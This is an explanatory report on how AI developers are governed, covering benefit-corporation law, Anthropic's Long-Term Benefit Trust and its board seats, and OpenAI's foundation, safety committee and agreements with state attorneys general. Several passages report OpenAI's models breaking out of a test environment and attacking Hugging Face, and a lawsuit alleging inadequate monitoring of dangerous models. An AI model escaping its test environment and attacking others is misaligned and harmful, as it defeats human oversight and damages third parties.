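It is hard to count how many Delaware companies send the required statement, because most can send it to their shareholders without publishing it. Some other states require a public report. The law professor J. Haskell Murray checked benefit corporations in those states for *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015) and found that fewer than one in ten had complied. The study is old and most of the companies were small, so it is weak evidence about large listed companies with legal departments, but it does suggest that a duty to report achieves little when nobody enforces it.

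OpenAI has promised more than the statute requires. It must publish an annual report showing "progress toward its mission", and the first was due around the end of October 2026. That wording would allow a very general report, so Not For Private Gain asked for details that readers could check from year to year. These included what staff and money the nonprofit's safety committee has, and what the committee knew before OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

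The purposes of companies that have listed in this form seldom conflict with their business. Weil, a law firm, counts nearly two dozen Delaware public benefit corporations that trade publicly or plan to. Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, promises to make the industries it serves more productive and to create good jobs. Coursera, which sells online courses, promises wider access to education. Lemonade, an insurer, promises to make charitable giving a core part of its product. It gives away roughly $2 million a year, compared with revenue of more than $500 million in 2024.

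Veeva had been listed for more than seven years when it asked shareholders to approve the change in 2021. About 99% of the votes cast were in favour, although Ortutay reports that shareholders generally dislike the form because it gives the board more power. Investors may have trusted Veeva's management, or expected the purpose to cost them nothing. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". No listed benefit corporation seems yet to have turned down a very high bid for the sake of its purpose.

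Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, came closer to such a test, but it was an ordinary corporation. In 2017, under pressure from activist investors, it replaced its chief executive and cut staff. It then gave up its certification as a socially responsible company, which it could have kept only by becoming a public benefit corporation. Becoming one might not have preserved its earlier policy, since investors could still have voted for new directors.

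### How a company can drop the status

Giving up public benefit corporation status in Delaware used to be harder. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still contained a section on special votes for certain amendments and mergers, and a company needed approval from holders of two-thirds of its shares to give up the status. Legislators removed that rule in 2020. A company can now give up the status through an ordinary charter amendment, which the board proposes and holders of a majority of the votes approve.

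A company can do this quietly, as Elon Musk's xAI did. xAI incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the form, with a duty to pursue a positive effect on society and the environment. By May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, it had dropped the status. The public learned of the change only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it from state records.

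Keeping the status might not have changed much. A month after dropping it, xAI announced a data centre in Memphis, where it later ran gas turbines that residents blamed for air pollution. Nevada's law, like Delaware's, would not have let those residents sue the company for neglecting its public purpose. But the status would have given a director who objected to the turbines a legal reason to pursue the objection, and would have required the company to report on its effects. These provisions give outsiders very little protection if the people in control can remove the public purpose without telling anyone.

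### Is permission enough?

Critics object that the form allows directors to make public-spirited choices but doesn't require them to. Not For Private Gain warned during OpenAI's restructuring that the new company's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the charter added one. The text supports this objection, since almost any informed balance satisfies the statute and the people most likely to want a different balance have no right to sue.

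Defenders reply that permission matters when a company faces a takeover bid or a lawsuit, and the Twitter example and the MPower ruling support them. It matters much less in routine decisions. Anthropic's prospectus says that the company held back its most capable model until it had adequate safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue". An ordinary corporation could lawfully have done the same by citing its reputation or the risk of a costly accident, because judges seldom second-guess such decisions. The legal difference matters mainly when directors sell control, or when they openly choose something they expect to leave shareholders permanently worse off.

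The form may also influence directors who never face a lawsuit. Hart and Zingales argue that boards chase profit partly because they believe the law requires it. A charter that states a public purpose removes that belief, or that excuse, at little cost. Nobody seems to have measured whether boards then behave differently. The form does not restrain employees and suppliers who hold stakes in a company and can withdraw their work or computing power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers these stakeholders the greater threat to AI companies' missions.

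For a developer whose founders can already outvote everyone else, permission to refuse a hostile bid is worth less than it would have been to Twitter, since such a bid would fail anyway. Permission is worth more where shareholders can still press the board. In either case, a company that wants its purpose to bind has to add terms of its own, as OpenAI did under pressure from the attorneys general:

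| | Delaware's default | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the purpose | One of three interests to balance | The only consideration on safety and security |
| Report | To shareholders, every two years | To the public, every year |
| Changing the purpose | The board and a majority of votes | Also needs the nonprofit's written approval, after 21 days' notice to California's attorney general |
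| Who can go to court | Shareholders above the ownership threshold | Also California's attorney general, under the memorandum |

OpenAI accepted these terms because it began as a charity. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* reports that Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". A developer that began as a business has no such official to bargain with. It could still write most of these terms into its charter, but only if its founders and investors chose to, preferably before the purpose starts to cost them money.

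## Letting a trust choose most of the board

A public purpose lets directors resist investors, but investors who dislike the result can usually elect new directors. To prevent this, Anthropic gave the power to choose most of its directors to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to balance profit and purpose properly "at key junctures" when its decisions could affect people far outside the company. The trustees choose the people who oversee Anthropic rather than running it themselves, and they have been slow to make these appointments.

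### Trustees without beneficiaries

In an ordinary private trust, someone gives property to trustees, who must manage it for particular people, such as the giver's grandchildren. Those people can sue if the trustees waste the property. Courts long refused to recognise most private trusts that served a purpose instead of people, because nobody had the right to enforce them. Charities were the main exception, since a public official such as an attorney general can take their trustees to court.

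Delaware's statute on purpose trusts lets a trust's founding document say who may enforce it. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, the lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust, described their choices in 2023 on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. If they don't, the company can sue them, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

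Neither the company nor its large stockholders would clearly defend the public's interests. The company acts through its board, so directors would have to sue the trustees who elected most of them. Large stockholders are more independent of the trustees, but they are more likely to complain that the trustees care too little about profit. Members of the public have no right to sue, even though the arrangement is meant for humanity's long-term benefit.

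### One share that elects four directors

The trust holds only Class T stock, a special class that Anthropic created for it at the close of its Series C funding round in 2023. Lichtenberg reports that the trust held 1,000 of these shares until 17 September 2026, when Anthropic merged them into one. The share carries no right to the company's profits or assets and has no expiry date.

A Delaware charter can give the holders of one class of stock the right to fill particular board seats, no matter how many other shares exist. Under this arrangement, the holder of Anthropic's Class T share elects four of the company's seven directors and can remove them, but generally has no other vote. The other three seats go to a general vote, in which the co-founders hold a narrow majority through their Class F share.

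In 2023 the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was to rise to two and then to three, a majority, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic did not publish the timetable, and Pasricha's *The People With Power at AI Pioneer Anthropic* says only that the trust would gain its majority at "an unspecified future date". According to Longterm Wiki's summary, an earlier version of the charter set the last step for November 2024. The board later grew to seven seats, four of them for the trust to fill.

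Phasing in control let investors see how the trustees behaved before the trustees could outvote them. The drawback was that for the first year and a half the trust could warn the board but not overrule it.

### How trustees join and leave

Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Since then the trustees, who serve one-year terms, have elected their own successors, much as the boards of many American hospitals do. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about each candidate and consider their views, but don't need their approval.

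Short terms let the trustees drop a colleague who neglects the job, but they also make it easy to drop one who is merely difficult. A trustee who wants to challenge the company over several years has to keep the other trustees' support every year, and they may value good relations with management.

### What trustees can find out and what they can do

Under an agreement with Anthropic, the trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid effort that clearly outweighs any benefit to the trust. These exceptions look reasonable, but the company decides first whether they apply, and trustees can't easily object when it withholds information they don't know exists.

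The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model and the transfer of most of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to act before an irreversible step. Neither example covers the ordinary release of a new model to customers.

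The trust can stop company decisions only indirectly, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes it as able to stop them. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Formally, then, management and the board were responsible for Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations. The trustees could have advised on that decision but not ordered it.

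If the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could ask for the test results and try to persuade the four directors they elect to block the release. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them with people who agreed, and the new directors could outvote the other three and dismiss the chief executive. Each step takes time, though, and the release might be a few days away, so the trust is better suited to correcting months of carelessness than to stopping one bad decision.

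### The removal clause before the listing

The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried argued to Fortune (2026) that guardians whom nobody can remove may do great damage. Anthropic's lawyers considered a similar worry. They wrote that the trustees could change the trust's powers by agreement with the stockholders or, until the trust gained its majority, with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change those powers without the trustees' consent, under a removal clause that some writers call a kill switch. The lawyers said that the required majority would grow over time, because the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

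Commentators often put that majority at 85%, a figure from an earlier version of Anthropic's charter. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, summarises that version with the help of an automated check. From November 2025, a year after the trust was due to gain its board majority, stockholders could use either of two routes. One required 85% of the voting power, and the other required the agreement of the holders of 75% of the founders' voting stock. Before that date, according to another Longterm Wiki entry, the first route required only 75% of the voting power, and the second also depended on holders of preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually buy.

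Anyone with more than 15% of the votes could block the 85% route. The seven co-founders own about 240 million shares each, so five of them hold 71% of the founders' stock and six hold 86%. Five would have fallen short of the share needed for the founders' route, so any two founders could have blocked it. To protect the trust completely, its supporters had to block both routes.

This rule was no longer in the charter when Anthropic amended it in September 2026. loops found no provision there that let other shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed Anthropic to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes consented. loops concluded that any way of removing the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

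It matters whether the clause is in the charter or the trust agreement. Only the board can propose a charter amendment, and the trust elects most of the board. A class of shares can also generally veto amendments that take away its special rights. A majority of stockholders who needed a charter amendment might therefore never get to vote on one. If the trust agreement lets outsiders change the trust directly, they can probably avoid both obstacles.

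### Founders and employees after the listing

When Anthropic went public, it added employees as another group of voters. Every employee except the co-founders can receive Class E stock, which has no economic rights and, according to Anthropic's prospectus, carries votes "only on certain limited matters". Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that employees would have tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI describes these as votes on "specified protections".

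Those descriptions fit Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, in which the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If that is right, the employees decide the outcome when the founders and trustees disagree.

The founders hold their Class F share through a company that normally votes as a majority of them decide. Four of the seven would be enough to commit it. The change looks like this:

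| | Who could remove the trust | Who could block removal |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier charter, from November 2025 | Holders of 85% of the votes; or a group that included holders of 75% of the founders' stock | Holders of more than 15% of the votes, if they could also block the founders' route, for example with two founders |
| After the listing, on Mowshowitz's reading | Four founders together with the employees | Four founders, or the employees |

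Outside investors lost most of their say in the decision. If Anthropic had kept the 85% rule and counted the founders' new votes towards it, the founders would have needed another 34.9 percentage points from the public shares, which carry 49.9% of the vote. That is about 70% of the public vote, although the founders own some of those shares themselves. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders need none of the public vote, so public shareholders cannot protect the trust even if they think it is the best reason to own Anthropic's stock.

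This protects the trust better in one respect, because investors who want faster profits can no longer combine to abolish it. But the danger now comes from the founders, fewer of whom have to agree than the founders' route used to require. Trustees are most likely to clash with the people who run the company, and those people control one of the two approvals needed to remove the trustees.

Much then depends on the employees. They know more about the models than any outside shareholder, and many presumably joined because they care about the mission. But the founders decide whom to hire and promote, and employees' shares could lose value if the trustees demanded a delay. In November 2023, a revolt among OpenAI's employees helped bring back the chief executive, Sam Altman, four days after the board fired him (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).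 Anthropic's employees might do the same for a popular founder, especially against trustees whom few of them have met.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic employees who join a competitor lose their Class E stock. This stops rivals from collecting votes in the company by hiring its staff. It also means a researcher who resigns over safety and joins another AI company has no say if the founders later turn against the trust.

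The founders' share ends once fewer than three of them have been left in the holding company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no such limit. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that the directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time. A bidder cannot win a majority of the board while the trust elects four of the seven directors, so the staggered terms matter most if the trust has also lost its power.

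Anthropic has planned for the Class T share ending up with someone who has no commitment to its mission. Directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, but these would be a weak substitute for the trustees because they leave directors so much freedom.

### A majority that lasted five weeks

The trust chose its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later. If the timetable in the earlier charter is right, the trust should have gained the power to fill a third seat six months before it chose Hastings. It did not use that power until February 2026, when it chose Chris Liddell, who had served in Donald Trump's first White House.

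In April 2026 the trust added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. For the first time, directors chosen by the trust outnumbered the others, about 17 months after the trust had become entitled to a majority. Kreps left on 22 May, and the majority was gone after little more than five weeks. On 7 October loops still listed the seat as vacant:

| Elected by | Directors in early October 2026 |
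|---|---|
| The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacant seat |
| Common stockholders | Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president) |
| Preferred stockholders | Yasmin Razavi, of the venture firm Spark Capital |

If one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board were vacant, its three remaining directors could tie with the other three. The chief executive could then break the tie under the September charter, unless the vote involved a conflict of interest, and the trust could lose to management despite its formal control of the board. The trustees could prevent this by filling the seat, but it is harder to find a qualified and willing director during a crisis than in the months before one. In the prospectus, the company promises the trust a majority of the board's "authorized members," which means a majority of seats, including vacant ones.

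The trust has also been short of trustees. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano left the following April to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. That left three trustees until June 2025, when Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank, joined. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had become a trustee, but Lichtenberg's list of trustees in October did not include him.

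Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, is the only one of the original five trustees still there. The other trustees in October were Fontaine, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was empty. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment five days before the prospectus came out.

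The delays may have innocent explanations, since good candidates are busy and many have ties to other AI companies that would rule them out. But investors and founders had no trouble keeping their own seats filled, and for most of its existence the trust has had less influence than its documents allowed.

When the prospectus came out in October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of two of the trust's directors, Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan has useful experience from an industry that must test its products on patients and satisfy a regulator before selling them. Neither director has a background in AI research, so the committee presumably depends on Anthropic's own staff to explain test results.

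Shareholders have also lost an ordinary protection because the trust controls most board seats. Nasdaq therefore treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require its nominating committee to consist of independent directors. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

### Who picked the trustees, and what the public can read

Critics point out that Anthropic chose the first trustees, who were supposed to stand up to it. Someone had to make the first appointments, but the trustees now elect their own successors, and four of the original five have left. Still, the trustees may keep choosing people like the original members, and because they must consult the chief executive, management has a chance to discourage candidates it dislikes. Having an outsider nominate one or two trustees would have answered the objection more convincingly.

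The trust's secrecy was easier to fix. For three years, outsiders had to judge the trust from a blog post, the lawyers' description and whatever they could find in the charter. On 7 October, loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, along with a Voting Agreement that might affect how the trust chose directors. On 22 October, Bilanz still called the trust opaque.

Four days later the trust agreement became public as Exhibit 99.1 to the prospectus. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, but outsiders got their first proper look at the trust's rules in the exhibits. A company that registers its shares must file its most important agreements, which Anthropic had been free to keep private until then. loops had guessed this might happen, and argued that a delay of a month or two would not do much harm.

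The listing should also make it harder to weaken the trust without anyone noticing. A listed company must generally report within four business days when it changes its charter or when a director joins or leaves. Anthropic therefore could not drop the trust as quietly as xAI dropped its benefit status.

Securities law does not require the trustees to publish what they asked Anthropic for, whether they received it, or why they chose one director over another. Outsiders can now check what powers the trustees have, but the directors' names are the only evidence of whether the trustees have used them. A yearly count of requests made and refused would reveal no trade secrets.

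### Governance experts or AI experts

Mowshowitz writes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its current membership supports this. Anthropic's prospectus describes trustees "with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise", but none of the four trustees in October had made a career in AI safety. Christiano had, and the trust has not replaced that experience since 2024.

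In the trust's defence, trustees choose directors rather than evaluate models. Bernanke ran an institution that had to resist political and market pressure, and that experience may be better preparation for the job than a doctorate in machine learning. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. Many leading AI safety researchers work for AI companies, or would like to, so a trust of them might have more conflicts of interest.

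This defence has some merit, but it would be stronger if the directors had the expertise the trustees lack. Neither the trustees nor the safety committee could easily tell when management's account of a model was too optimistic. The trustees can request "resources" as well as information, and paying for independent technical advisers would be a sensible use of that right. One trustee with deep knowledge of AI safety would also help, and a seat was vacant.

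### Newspapers have tried something similar

The trustees answer to one another each year, to large stockholders who might sue, and to founders and employees who might remove them. All of these people have an interest in Anthropic. Newspapers have used trusts to protect a public purpose for much longer, and have set them up in some other ways.

The Scott Trust has protected The Guardian since 1936, when the family that owned the paper gave up its shares. The trust became a limited company in 2008 and owns the newspaper's parent company outright. Its investment fund of more than £1 billion lets it cover years of losses without anyone else's approval. It has no outside shareholders, but it still faces disputes. In December 2024 it approved the sale of The Observer, The Guardian's Sunday sister paper, despite strikes by journalists at both papers.

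Anthropic's trust controls a much larger company and has no money of its own to invest in it. The trust cannot protect Anthropic from suppliers who are also financiers. Google tied as much as $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that $10 billion of Google's offer remained after the listing, and that Broadcom sells Anthropic equipment, offers to lend it money for the bills and has bought about $1 billion of its stock. Trustees can choose directors who will resist such partners, but Anthropic will still need computing power.

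The New York Times Company's structure is closer to Anthropic's. The company is publicly traded, but a trust of the Ochs-Sulzberger family owns most of the Class B shares, which elect about 70% of the directors. The family also has much of its wealth in the company, which gives its trustees reason both to protect the paper and to keep it profitable. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, so they aren't tempted to favor their own financial gain, but they also lose no money if they are inattentive.

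Reuters, the news agency, is the most useful precedent. When it went public in 1984, it gave a single special share to a company of trustees, who could use it to outvote all other shareholders if a bidder threatened the agency's independence. The nomination committee that vets candidates for trustee has included judges of the European Court of Human Rights, so people with no interest in the business help choose the trustees. The trustees were still willing to support the takeover by Thomson, a Canadian publisher, that created Thomson Reuters in 2008, even though it gave the Thomson family far more than the 15% that the rules normally allowed a single shareholder.

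## Putting a nonprofit or foundation in control

OpenAI's founders set up a nonprofit in 2015 that later created the business, whereas Anthropic created its trust to oversee a company that already existed. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints every director of OpenAI's business. One of the foundation's committees can also stop a release, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do. Because the foundation is a charity, two state officials can take it to court if it neglects its mission.

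### Why a state attorney general has a say

A nonprofit corporation has directors but no shareholders. It may make a profit, but it must spend it on its stated purpose and cannot pay it out to the people in charge. It may also own a business, or hold the shares that elect a business's directors, and that business can sell other shares to ordinary investors.

Shareholders monitor a company's directors because their own money is at risk. A charity has no shareholders, its beneficiaries are often too numerous to organise, and courts seldom let them sue, so state law makes the attorney general responsible for overseeing charities. For OpenAI, that means the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California. California's charity law also covers charities based elsewhere that do business or hold assets in the state. The California Attorney General cites this law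 in the 2025 memorandum with OpenAI.

Both officials therefore had a lot of bargaining power when OpenAI wanted to restructure. A charity can't simply give away its assets, and control of a leading AI company is a very valuable asset. Investors had also made billions of dollars conditional on the deal, so even the threat of a lawsuit put that money at risk.

### From capped profits to a 26% stake

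By 2019 OpenAI needed more money than donors would give. It set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled and others could invest in. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

In 2024, the year after the board's failed dismissal of Sam Altman, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) recounts how the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pushed OpenAI to drop that part of the plan. On 28 October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, under the foundation's control. The restructuring removed the profit caps. In their place, the foundation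 received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors held the rest.

Whether this was a good exchange for the foundation depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps would have let investors take the first $1 trillion of the company's value (an invented figure). If OpenAI is worth $1.2 trillion, the foundation would get $200 billion under the old rules and $312 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI is worth $5 trillion, it would get $4 trillion under the old rules and $1.3 trillion under the new ones. The break-even point is about $1.35 trillion. The foundation is therefore better off under the new rules if OpenAI's value grows modestly, but worse off in the extreme case the caps were meant for, where AI has transformed the economy and a few investors own the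 results. OpenAI also gave the foundation a warrant, a right to more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which makes up for part of the loss.

### What the agreements require

California's terms are in a memorandum that both sides signed, and Delaware's are in a "statement of no objection". The two largely match. The most important rule, that the company's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, came up earlier with OpenAI's charter. The other main terms each have a weak point:

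| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing directors | The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The foundation's board may give up the special stock that carries this power |
| Consent | The foundation must approve a change of mission or governance guidelines, a sale of the company or its main assets, and most new shares that vote on directors | Most of the people giving consent also sit on the company's board |
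| Safety and Security Committee | It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release | The contract that gives it an approval right is not public |
| Separate directors | The committee's chair, and within a year one more foundation director, must stay off the company's board | All the others may sit on both |
| Resources | The company must give the foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge | The foundation has to ask |
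| Notice | California's attorney general gets 21 days' warning before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, weaker rights for its special stock or a headquarters outside the state | The memorandum contains no express veto |
| Meetings | Senior company staff are available to the attorney general's office every quarter, and a foundation committee twice a year | Neither side has to publish anything about them |

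The foundation's power over the board comes from holding special stock, called Class N, not from the size of its ownership stake, so new investors can dilute its 26% stake without gaining control. The foundation has the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them, so someone else might be able to remove them too. That would matter less than it seems, because the foundation would choose the replacement.

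The Safety and Security Committee is the most unusual part of the design, and it is more independent now than it was at first. When Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August 2024, OpenAI listed Altman among the members, even though the committee was supposed to check his decisions. Altman left the following month, and Kolter became chair. Under the agreements, Kolter may attend all of the company's board meetings as an observer and must receive the same information as the directors.

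The committee does not normally have to approve a model before its release. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal group of staff assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or a designated person decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can step in, but if it does nothing, the decision stands. This is still faster than Anthropic's arrangement, because the committee could act the same day without replacing any directors, provided it knew of a reason to.

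Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had held up others, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which reports the testimony, points out that the public doesn't know which models these were or what worried the committee. Two delays without pushback could mean that the system works well, or that the committee has so far made only requests the company didn't much mind.

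### New directors, two lawsuits and a possible listing

In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a large financial company that is an OpenAI customer. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees, to its board. Christiano joined the Safety and Security Committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so the foundation had its second separate director about six weeks before the deadline.

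In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that no developer was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. OpenAI's committee now had two members with careers in AI safety, unlike Anthropic's trust.

The courts have said little about the structure. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to remove Altman and undo the conversion to a for-profit business. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a jury found Musk had filed too late and the judge dismissed the case. The verdict left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Because a private donor's case can easily fail on timing alone, even more of the work of enforcing that purpose falls to the attorneys general.

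The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, names both the foundation and the company as defendants. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring, which led to the July attack on Hugging Face. The allegations have not yet been tested in court.

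A listing would also test the agreements. The foundation's consent rights cover most new shares with a vote on directors, so OpenAI could sell the public stock without that vote, if investors accept those terms. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who worries about guardians nobody can remove, predicts that if investors refuse, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 terms (Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). But a listing might also make the committee's secret contract public, as it did Anthropic's trust agreement.

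### Nine people on both boards

The foundation has eleven directors, and nine of them also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to control. If the company's board decided that a sale or a large contract served the mission, and the foundation had to approve it, nine of the foundation's eleven directors would be reviewing their own board's decision.

Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about the two delays partly answers this criticism, but it concerns the committee, whose chair sits on only one board. There is still no public example of the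 full foundation board overruling the company.

Some directors also have financial interests in OpenAI's business partners. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company, Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares in the chip maker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements. Bret Taylor chairs both of OpenAI's boards and runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI. The agreements require most of the company's directors to be independent but let the company's board decide who qualifies as independent.

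The overlap between the boards has some merit, because a separate board might know too little about the company to control it, and in 2025 the foundation had no staff of its own to brief one. The better solution is to give separate directors good information, as Kolter's right to attend meetings does. Two directors out of eleven can't win a vote on their own, though they can ask awkward questions.

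They also have little help. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employed anyone to oversee the company. The foundation had made its first full-time hires that March, mainly for grantmaking, and still had no chief executive. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", although the nonprofit's committee can halt a release. The foundation can remedy the lack of staff, because the agreements oblige the company to provide any it reasonably needs, and the foundation's own board decides what is reasonable in a dispute.

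### A guardian that owns the shares

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the OpenAI Foundation has a large financial interest in the company it oversees. OpenAI raised money in March 2026 at a valuation of about $852 billion (Daiwa Institute of Research, 2026), and by September the foundation's stake was worth nearly $200 billion. Almost everything the foundation hopes to do for medicine, jobs and AI safety depends on that stake.

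If the committee halts an important release and the company's value falls by 10%, the foundation loses about $20 billion. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, so the loss would equal twenty years of grants at that rate. Because the foundation is a stockholder, directors must ignore the loss on a plain reading of the mission-only rule. But a director could sincerely argue that $20 billion of medical research is part of benefiting humanity, and the rule would then allow directors to consider the loss.

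The foundation could reduce the conflict by selling shares and investing elsewhere. It could presumably do this without losing its say over the board, because its control depends on the Class N stock. But shares are hard to sell while the company is unlisted, so the foundation, like the investors it is meant to resist, has a reason to want a public offering at a good price.

A financial stake has some value, because a nonprofit or foundation with nothing to lose may carelessly let the company fail, and a bankrupt OpenAI could not make anybody safer. The problem is that the stake is so large and the controlling body holds nothing else.

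Suppliers still have leverage over OpenAI, as they do over Anthropic. In the 2025 deal, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, according to Fortune.

### An enforcer with other things to do

The attorneys general are the only outsiders who can clearly enforce the foundation's duties, but they also supervise thousands of other charities, and most of their offices act only after a scandal. In *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, Cindy Lott and colleagues (2016) counted roughly 350 full-time staff doing this work across all the American states.

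The state attorneys general who oversee charities are politicians, and may care about something other than a charity's purpose. The trust that controls Hershey, the chocolate maker, exists to support a school for poor children. In 2002 it decided to sell the company to diversify its investments, and Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on the news. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, obtained an injunction because a sale might hurt the town, and the trustees abandoned the plan. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, 2008) estimates that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, some of which belonged to the school's trust.

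The first term of California's memorandum with OpenAI keeps the headquarters of both the foundation and the company in California. This helps the state's tax revenue and keeps OpenAI within reach of the state's charity law, but it has no obvious connection to whether a model is safe.

Bonta's lawsuit shows that an attorney general will sometimes act. It is less clear that the 2025 agreement helped. Bonta is suing under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which also apply to companies with no connection to a charity. The memorandum also promised the office timely information about OpenAI's operations, but Bonta had to issue a subpoena in September, and he complains that the answers were mostly public material and redacted messages. If that is true, the office still needed the power to compel documents despite the regular meetings.

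### Why the terms may bind more than a private promise

*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, describes the result as a substantial improvement on the original plan, although the group thought the restructuring violated the charity's purpose. The case for the agreements is that OpenAI cannot end them alone, whereas a company can withdraw a voluntary safety commitment at any time. California's memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court hears any dispute. The attorney general also made the decision not to object conditional on OpenAI having told the truth, and can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review a major change.

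The appointment of separate directors offers a rough comparison. Anthropic's trust took about 17 months to use its right to a board majority, and no public official held it to a deadline. OpenAI had a year to find a second separate director and found one in time, while a state official and a group of critics monitored the deadline. Christiano's appointment also came weeks after the Hugging Face attack, so bad publicity may have contributed.

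Investors also have no clause that lets them remove OpenAI's guardians. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call such guardians "fully insulated" and regard this as a danger to investors. That insulation is the main attraction for people who worry about investor pressure.

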